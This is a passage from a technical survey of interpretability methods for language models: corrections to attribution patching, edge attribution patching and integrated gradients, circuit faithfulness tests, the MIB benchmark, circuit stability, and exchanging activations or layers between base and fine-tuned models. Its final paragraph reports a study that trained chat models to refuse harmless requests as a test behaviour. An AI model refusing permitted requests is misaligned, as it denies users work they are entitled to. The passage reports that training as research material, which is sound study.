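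One step is not enough for a saturated attention weight. For the score that moves from 6 to −2, the correction raises the predicted drop from 0.020 to only 0.098, because the curve is nearly flat at 6 and the steep part further on can't be predicted well from the curvature there. Zhang and Wang handle large changes by splitting the path into several steps and computing a new gradient and correction at the start of each. With five steps, the predicted drop is 0.92, close to the true 0.878. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, while compute grows in proportion to the number of steps.

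They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
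| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction can change which nodes a researcher finds. One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moves it up to 12th. But on Pythia-410M, a single step of the correction more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to activation changes too large for the expansion. On factual completion, most of the error remains even after five steps. Averaging gradients along the path should approach the exact effect, yet it also left 64% of the error on factual completion in Pythia-410M. Either the curve is very irregular there, or something other than curvature separates the estimates from the exact patches.

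Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to nonlinearity in the rest of the network and little to the patched component itself. For neurons patched before their nonlinear function, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. However, this correction leaves out how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output, so it would probably fail even if all the nonlinearity were in the neuron itself.

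Their other measurements also suggest that a larger share of the error is local for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they patched neurons before the nonlinear function and 4.3% after it. An exact patch has the same effect at either point, so most of that difference must come from the function itself. The diagnosis is more plausible for attention heads, which have no comparable function between their outputs and the residual stream.

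### Deciding which estimates to correct

Zhang and Wang also turn the curvature term into a reliability score by dividing its size by the size of the original estimate. In the two-entry example the score is 0.16/1.0 = 0.16, and for the saturated attention weight it is about 4. They recommend correcting the estimates for components that score above a threshold of 0.1 to 0.3. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

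With a threshold of 0.1 on GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the full improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. It is unclear how much this really saves, because scoring a component already requires computing its curvature term, and the one-step correction just adds that term to the estimate. The score seems more useful for deciding where to use a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

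A similar difficulty affects the running times. Zhang and Wang describe computing the corrections for all components from one joint product. If $\delta_i$ is the change in node $i$ and $H_{ij}$ holds the second derivatives between nodes $i$ and $j$, the joint product assigns node $i$ a correction of $\tfrac12\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$. This sum includes node $i$'s interactions with every other node, whereas an exact patch of node $i$ alone reflects only the $j = i$ term. Isolating that term generally takes a separate product for each node, so the correction requires much more computation in a network with many neurons.

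### Learning from a few exact patches

Patching a node exactly gives its true effect, which shows how far off its estimate was. If other nodes have similar errors, that one measurement can help correct their estimates too. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in Guided-AP, which has one version for a single prompt and another for many prompts of the same task.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP patches a small sample of nodes drawn evenly from the whole ranking, takes the median of their errors and adds it to every estimate it has not checked. It uses the remaining exact patches on the nodes with the largest scores. Suppose the errors in a sample of five are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. The median, 0.03, is a sensible correction for a typical node. The one outlier raises the mean to 0.124, which would overcorrect almost all nodes.

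Correcting the estimates using a sample of 256 exact measurements per layer lowered the average error on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with spending the same running time on checking the largest scores. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. Applying the median error of the top-ranked nodes to the rest raised the average error in eight of nine settings.

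Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma-2-9B, so Guided-AP mainly helps someone who needs accurate values for the whole list. Even then, whether it is faster depends on the task. On the indirect-object task, Guided-AP reduced the error in Gemma-2-9B to 1% of the total effect 7.9 times faster than checking the largest scores did. On subject-verb agreement, checking just 32 neurons was faster, and on factual completion Guided-AP did not get the error down to 1%.

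The version for many prompts estimates each component's average error from calibration prompts and adds it to that component's average score on new ones. On factual completion, this cut the error of the average scores by 75% to 79% for attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without running exact patches on the new prompts, but on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%.

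An added correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.10, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves 0.15, which is worse than no correction. Zhang and colleagues suspect the failure arose because they patched each component mostly on prompts where its score was large, and its errors there may not be typical. They also estimate that the calibration saves more compute than it uses only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. Guided-AP has not been tested on open-ended behaviours such as refusal, where errors may vary more between prompts than they do in short template sentences.

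### When exact patching is misleading too

All of these corrections aim to match the result of an exact patch, so even a perfect match would have the limits of exact patching. One is self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour to compensate for a damaged one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

Suppose a name mover head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference. When a patch removes this contribution, a backup head restores 70% of it, or 1.4, so the metric falls by only 0.6. Exact patching gives 0.6, and a perfect estimate would too. This is the correct effect of patching this head alone, but it understates the head's contribution before the patch.

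Self-repair can also make the estimate less accurate. As in the cancellation described above, the patch causes a direct loss of 2.0 and an indirect gain of 1.4 from the backup head, for a net loss of 0.6. If the linear approximation overstates the gain by 10%, the estimated loss is 0.46. If it misses the backup head's response, the estimated loss is 2.0. The second estimate is further from the exact patching result but closer to the head's ordinary contribution, so a score can be informative even when it disagrees with exact patching.

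Kramár and colleagues expect GradDrop to help somewhat, since one of its terms removes the layer that does the repair. In a 12-layer model, that term would be 2.0 and the other ten would be 0.6, for a score of 8.0/11, or about 0.73. The head's score would rise a little, but the average would still mostly reflect the ten terms that measure the repaired effect.

Researchers can also measure only the direct effect, which takes little compute for every node and excludes any later compensation. But this misses nodes that affect the answer only through other nodes. For example, a head that detects the repeated name at an earlier position has no direct effect on the answer, though the circuit depends on it.

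For comparison, Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which removes a term from the softmax's backward pass. The term is associated with self-repair, which otherwise makes gradients understate a node's importance. When checked against exact patches of single heads, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. Some disagreement is expected if a method counts contributions that the network can repair during an exact patch. Zhang and Wang therefore treat the result as evidence that GIM has a different purpose, since its developers designed it to find sets of edges that work together.

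Backup heads raise the opposite problem, because attribution patching tends to flag them even though patching them exactly, one at a time, shows little effect. Correcting their scores toward the exact values would lower their ranking, and the search would then miss a redundant part of the circuit that it had found partly by accident.

Patching the name movers and their backups together exposes such redundancy more directly, because the backups can no longer compensate. Scores for single nodes, however accurate, cannot replace this test. Zhang and colleagues caution that a low error on individual effects does not imply that the selected nodes will reproduce the behaviour when patched as a group.

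## From edge scores to a circuit, and how the circuit is tested

Node scores show which components matter for a behaviour but not how they connect. Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the same linear approximation to edges and builds a circuit from the edges with the largest scores.

### Scoring and ranking edges

Patching an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ changes only the part of $v$'s input that comes from $u$. Every other node still receives $u$'s original output. To estimate the effect of putting the corrupted value into the clean run, EAP multiplies the change in $u$'s output, $z_u$, by the gradient of the metric with respect to $v$'s input:

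$$s(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_v\, m$$

In the earlier example, the head's output changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.1), a change of (−0.8, −0.4). If only two later nodes, A and B, read that output, and the gradient is (0.9, 0) at A's input and (0.1, −0.5) at B's, then the edge to A scores −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72, and the edge to B scores −0.8 × 0.1 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = +0.12. The head supports the behaviour through A and works slightly against it through B. Its node score is the sum, −0.60, which doesn't show that the two effects have opposite signs.

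EAP needs no more passes than attribution patching of nodes, because those passes already give the change in every output and the gradient at every input. Each edge's score is then a single dot product. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This is more than the 9,504 pairs of heads mentioned earlier, because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and the embeddings, MLPs and final output also have edges.

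Syed and colleagues average the scores over a set of prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top $k$. The method does not determine $k$, so they report results for every value.

### The comparison with ACDC

ACDC, the older automated method, starts with the full graph, patches edges exactly and removes those that hardly affect the metric. Each test takes another forward pass. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already traced by hand: identifying the indirect object, completing the documentation of a Python function, and "Greater-Than", in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

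For each circuit size, they measured what share of the known circuit's edges a method kept and what share of all other edges it wrongly kept. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. EAP had the largest area on two tasks and the largest average over all three. On the remaining task, ACDC had the largest area when it used the KL divergence, which EAP can't use because the gradient of the KL divergence starts at zero.

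The comparison treats the hand-traced circuits as correct, but Syed and colleagues acknowledge that people may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. A method could lose points for finding a real edge that the original researchers missed.

EAP succeeds despite inaccurate estimates. On the documentation task, the estimated and exact effects agreed only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues interpret as EAP roughly doubling the true effects, though noise in the estimates would also flatten the line. Rough scores can still separate important edges from the rest. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Running ACDC on the edges EAP kept gave better results on the documentation task than EAP alone, so Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP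 first and then ACDC.

### Averaging gradients along a path

To find out why some estimates were so poor, Syed and colleagues took the edge with the largest score and gradually moved its activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. The metric followed a concave curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off, so the slope at the clean end overstated the total change. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way. A saturated attention weight makes the slope understate the change, because its curve starts flat and then steepens.

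Both errors come from measuring the slope at only one point. Hanna and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the slope along the path. Multiplying the average slope by the distance travelled gives the exact change if the average covers every point, and a good approximation if it covers a few.

Consider again the attention score that moves from 6 to −2, where the true fall in the attention weight is 0.878 and the slope at 6 predicts only 0.020. Divide the path into five equal parts and measure the slope of the sigmoid in the middle of each:

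| Attention score | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.105 | 0.240 | 0.178 |

The average slope is 0.1109, and 0.1109 × 8 gives a predicted fall of 0.887.

In practice, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) does not move each activation along its own path. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. With $e$ and $e'$ for the clean and corrupted embeddings and $T$ for the number of steps, the score is

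$$s(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(e' + \tfrac{t}{T}(e - e')\right)$$

Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP, however many edges there are. With one step, the two methods are identical. EAP-IG measures the slope at the end of each part of the path rather than the middle. In the sigmoid example this would give 0.779, less accurate than the 0.887 from midpoints but far better than the 0.020 from a single slope. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, because the output on a blended prompt differs from the output on the clean one, so the gradient is no longer zero.

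Blending the embeddings changes every activation in the network at once, and an attention score in a deep layer need not move evenly from 6 to −2. Even with infinitely many steps, EAP-IG would not give the exact effect of patching one edge. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's. Its scores correlated better with the exact effects (above 0.8 on every task), but EAP ranked the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a circuit.

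The simpler method of averaging the gradients from just the two unblended prompts matched or beat EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. This suggests that EAP-IG helps mainly because it doesn't rely on the clean prompt's gradient alone, which may be unrepresentative, and not because it follows the path closely.

### Testing a circuit for faithfulness

If a set of edges accounts for a behaviour, the model should still show that behaviour when the rest of the network carries no useful information. Hanna and colleagues test this by running the model on the clean prompt while replacing every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. The input to each node $v$ becomes

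$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z_u^{\text{corrupted}} \right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ during the test itself. If $u$ has received some corrupted inputs, its output reflects them, and the damage carries forward. Including every edge gives the ordinary clean run, and including none gives the corrupted run.

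Faithfulness is the share of the gap between those two runs that the circuit preserves:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.8 in the test, the faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.2 would score 1.2, probably because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. A score above 1 makes the circuit a worse description of the model, because the circuit performs the task better than the model does.

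On the six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's when both used the task's own metric. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 on naming the country of a capital city. On identifying indirect objects, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patches soon exceeded 0.8. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better wherever the two methods differed noticeably.

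A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still fail this test. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-traced indirect-object circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. Overlap gives every node or edge equal weight, but the model may depend heavily on one connection, such as the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

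They found the same problem when they ran one task's circuit on another task. Very high and very low overlap predicted whether the circuit would work, but moderate overlap did not. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category ("diamonds, and other gems") had an overlap of 0.58, measured as the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in at least one of the two circuits. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.20 on the category task. A symmetric measure of overlap cannot explain this difference, because it gives the same value in both directions.

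A faithfulness test can fail to show that a circuit omits redundant parts, such as backup heads, because the circuit may preserve the behaviour without them. Researchers check for this by corrupting the circuit and leaving everything else intact. If much of the behaviour survives, the circuit is incomplete.

### From a list of edges to a connected circuit

The top $k$ edges might not form a path from the input to the output. A node with no incoming edge in the circuit receives only corrupted values during the test, so it carries no information about the clean prompt. A node with no outgoing edge can't affect the answer. Hanna and colleagues remove both kinds of node along with their edges, and repeat until no such nodes are left.

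For example, suppose a small network has these scores:

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 |
| B → output | 0.8 |
| embeddings → C | 0.3 |
| C → output | 0.2 |
| embeddings → A | 0.02 (a severe underestimate) |

The top three edges leave A without an input and C without an output. Removing A takes away B's only input, so B must be removed too, and nothing remains.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with a greedy search that starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a node already in the circuit. Here it would pick B → output, A → B, C → output and embeddings → C, in that order, which completes a path through C. The search guarantees that every node can reach the output, but A still has no input, so pruning removes A and B until the search adds the fifth edge.

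A similar problem occurred on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, and many of the heads it selected had no inputs. Pruning removed every edge from its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, and all its circuits of up to 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful. A reported circuit size should therefore be the size after pruning.

The search selects edges by absolute score, so it includes edges that reduce the metric. Selecting only edges with positive scores would give circuits that perform the task better but omit parts of the model that work against the answer.

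### Choosing the nodes

Hanna and colleagues use heads and MLPs as nodes. The resulting graph is small enough to search, but an edge from one MLP to another doesn't show which information passes between them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE rebuilds each activation only approximately, so they add the remaining error as a node of its own:

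$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \epsilon$$

The latents and the error term add up to the original activation, so the model computes exactly what it did before. Attribution patching then scores each latent and each error term at every token position.

Marks and colleagues tested this in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Human raters also found the latents easier to interpret. One circuit of 86 nodes contained latents that detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others that detected the boundaries of a phrase or clause modifying the subject, and others that promoted the matching verb form. This circuit was small enough to read, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it left out most of the behaviour.

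The error nodes complicate the comparison with neurons, because each error is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so some of the circuit's apparent compactness comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from the third layer onwards, because early components often respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

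Readable nodes have a practical advantage, though. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They looked through its circuit and removed the latents that seemed related to gender. On balanced data, profession accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and gender accuracy fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. Removing neurons instead raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%, even when they chose the neurons using balanced data.

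Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons have used the wrong neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each value in a list, then mixes the results to produce its output. Marks and colleagues used the entries of that output as their "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the values before mixing, which are more likely to have distinct roles because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

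On the same agreement tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE latents were still slightly better when Arora and colleagues scored the nodes with integrated gradients. When they used relevance patching instead, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and the rest of the model could hardly perform the task without them. Unlike SAE latents, neurons require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

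A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness, too many to inspect. They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Neurons can therefore support a readable explanation, but only after much manual selection.

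### The MIB benchmark

Most of these studies use different tasks, models and circuit sizes, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide a common benchmark with fixed prompt pairs for four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results into two scores. If $F(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges, then

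$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that perform the task well, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises circuits that perform either worse or better than the model, and its ideal value is 0. Some of the CMD scores are:

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions |
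|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended embeddings performs best on average. The version that blends activations, which Marks and colleagues use, is competitive but needs separate passes for each layer. Plain EAP does better in some cases, including the harder science questions. Circuits made of whole nodes do poorly partly because the benchmark counts each node as all of its outgoing edges when measuring circuit size.

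Exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests each edge separately, and those results may not predict the effect of corrupting thousands of edges together. To check the edges directly, they trained a model to contain a known circuit. On that model, exact patching scored 0.28 on the area measure described above, worse than random edges at 0.44. EAP scored 0.73, and EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81.

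Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the edges cover half of the range of $k$, while those with less than 2% cover only a fiftieth. If every circuit below 2% had a faithfulness of zero, this would add just 0.02 to the CMD. For a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to read, faithfulness at that size is a better guide than either score.

In a competition based on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with those from edge pruning, a slower method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Starting the edge pruning from EAP-IG's scores made it converge faster. On the private test set, the combination raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83, but the average CMD stayed at 0.03 to two decimal places. The combination was therefore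 better at finding edges that help with the task, but not at matching the model's behaviour. More recently, Arora and colleagues report that relevance patching outperforms the other attribution methods on MIB.

### How much circuits vary

All of these scores describe a circuit found from one dataset with one set of choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied what happens when either changes. They treat an edge's effect as varying from prompt to prompt, so its average over a dataset only estimates its average over all prompts of that kind. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, and used each to search for a circuit. They also paraphrased the prompts, changed how they corrupted them, and switched between scoring methods. They ran these tests on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B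 and the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B.

Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 150 would score 150/250, or 0.6. They found that circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. Only part of the variation comes from the approximation. When they patched every edge exactly in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the effects still varied considerably between prompts.

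Choosing a fixed number of edges makes the variation worse. Suppose a circuit keeps the top 200 edges, and the edges ranked 200th and 201st have average scores of 0.051 and 0.049, each with a standard error of 0.005. A slightly different dataset could easily reverse their order and so change which one is in the circuit. The swap may hardly affect faithfulness, so two circuits can contain different edges and work equally well. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuit changes. This also matters when comparing a base model with its chat version, because a difference between their circuits shows an effect of fine-tuning only if it exceeds the variation within each model.

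Some of the variation may be real. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B separately on each group. Comparing the rankings of all the edges, without choosing a cutoff, revealed roughly five families of groups with similar rankings. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number, although addition gives the same result in either order. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

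Averaging over such groups could produce a circuit that describes none of them well. However, Sun's evidence is only correlational and does not show that different circuits caused the difference in accuracy. A rank correlation over all of the model's roughly 79,000 edges also gives a lot of weight to edges that hardly affect the output, the problem Hanna and colleagues found with ranking measures.

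Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to reduce the dependence on prompt design by finding important components without corrupted prompts. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, uses the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights:

1. Write 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and average the gradients over the paraphrases. This preserves what they share and reduces the effect of wording.
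2. Within each layer, treating attention and MLPs separately, find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these averaged gradients.
3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share in those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients in its part of the layer point the same way.

They compared the rankings with those from EAP and EAP-IG on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, by corrupting the top-ranked heads and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. The new method performed about as well as the others or better. On four of the six tasks they present in most detail, corrupting the heads it ranked highest removed more of the behaviour within the first ten heads. On the indirect-object task, the top ten heads from both the new method and EAP-IG all belonged to the hand-traced circuit.

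These results show that paraphrases can replace corrupted prompts when ranking heads, which would help with behaviours such as refusal, where good prompt pairs are hard to write. The method still needs a metric that contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, and it ranks components without showing how they connect. The comparison also doesn't measure stability directly, because a ranking can identify causally important heads and still change when someone rewrites the prompts. The resampling test that Méloux and colleagues used would check stability more directly.

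## Comparing two models by exchanging their activations and layers

The methods so far are used to find a circuit inside one model. To find what fine-tuning changed, researchers can copy activations or layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version. If copying a part into the base model makes it behave more like the fine-tuned one, that part carries some of the change.

### Why the parts correspond

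A base model and its fine-tuned version can usually exchange parts, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little. Networks trained from different random starting weights normally can't, even if they share an architecture. Both may learn to detect whether a subject is plural, for example, but they may use different heads or different directions in the residual stream to do it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium to produce less toxic text and found that every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model's activations also tend to reconstruct the chat model's activations well, which suggests that the two models share most of their directions. The first version of Gemma 2B is a known exception, and its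 weights changed unusually far in chat training.

A null result from an exchange is weaker evidence than a positive one, because an exchange can fail when training has changed the direction that encodes a piece of information. Suppose later layers of the base model read the information along the direction (1, 0), but the fine-tuned model writes it along (0.5, 0.87), which is 60° away. The base model then picks up only half of the signal. At 90° it would pick up nothing, and the exchange would have no effect even though the exchanged component carries the information.

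One possible remedy is to translate activations from one model to the other. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to carry features from one model's residual stream to another's, even between models of different sizes. The map has its own fitted parameters, so anyone who uses it in an exchange has to check that the behaviour doesn't come from the map itself.

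### One prompt, two models

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. Cross-model activation patching uses two models and one prompt:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the base model again, but overwrite one node's activation with the value from the fine-tuned model, and record the metric once more.

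The effect is the share of the gap between the models that the exchange closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{tuned}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

Moving activations the other way, from the base model into the fine-tuned one, tests whether the fine-tuned model depends on the change at that node.

Giving both models the same request avoids having to find a closely matched harmless prompt, which is difficult for refusal. But the models differ in everything fine-tuning changed, including tone and format, so the metric has to isolate refusal.

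Mixing two models can also disrupt the computation in ways unrelated to the behaviour. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in an arithmetic experiment. The experiment transfers activations between two versions of a model twice, once from the same problem and once from a matched problem with the opposite carry, and subtracts the first effect from the second. Any disruption common to both transfers cancels out. The experiment covers only 15 pairs of problems, but the control would suit larger studies too.

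### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why training on arithmetic improves an apparently unrelated skill, remembering what is in which box. After "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and five more such statements, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. Goat was trained with LoRA, which learns a small addition to the weights, while FLoat was trained by changing the weights directly.

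They first traced a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads work out the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position to the end of the prompt, and a last group, the value fetchers, uses it to look up the object. They then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of every other head with its average. The table gives the accuracies:

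| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads from Llama-7B | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. In Goat, the original circuit alone outperforms all of Llama-7B, so training improved what these heads do together. Training also seems to have added other heads to the circuit, because the circuits that Prakash and colleagues traced directly in Goat and FLoat had 175 heads and roughly contained the original 72. Vicuna's high score is less informative, since Vicuna is hardly better at the task than Llama-7B. The test is also more lenient than the faithfulness tests on edges in the previous section, because it leaves all the MLPs intact.

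Putting the outputs of each group of heads from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B helps locate the improvement. The value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models, and the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. The value fetchers come last, so their output reflects every improvement upstream and is weak evidence of where the improvement arose. The gain from the position heads is better evidence that the fine-tuned models also encode the position more clearly.

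Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism. They studied one task, and Llama-7B already solved two thirds of the problems, so the conclusion may not extend to behaviours that a base model rarely shows.

### Exchanging whole layers

A coarser exchange replaces the weights of entire layers, producing a hybrid model. In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time. With half of the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunt style. When asked who had trained them, early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25, near the end of the network.

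The researchers suggest that the chat layers represent that the model is a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turn this into "ChatGPT", the most common chatbot in the base model's training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it further. The layer at which a behaviour appears also depends on the order of replacement. If a behaviour needs the chat versions of both layer 5 and layer 15, it appears at layer 15 when layers are replaced from the bottom up, and at layer 5 when they are replaced from the top down.

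Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, built hybrids by joining the lower layers of one training stage to the upper layers of another, and tested them on judgements with known answers. Fine-tuning made models worse on average at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, although simple classifiers could still read the right answer from the models' internal states. In the two models whose developers had released every training stage, the hybrids traced this change to the early layers. Fine-tuning made several models better at judging whether negated statements were true, and the hybrids linked that change to the middle layers. In neither case did the change come only from the last layers, as one might expect if fine-tuning had altered only the style of the answers.

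### Exchanging what the model keeps of the prompt

Exchanges can also target token positions. As a model writes its answer, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, and earlier tokens affect later ones only through this cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used LoRA to train three chat models on 12 narrow behaviours, one of which was refusing harmless requests. They then had the original chat model write its answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, and had the fine-tuned model write its answer using the original's.

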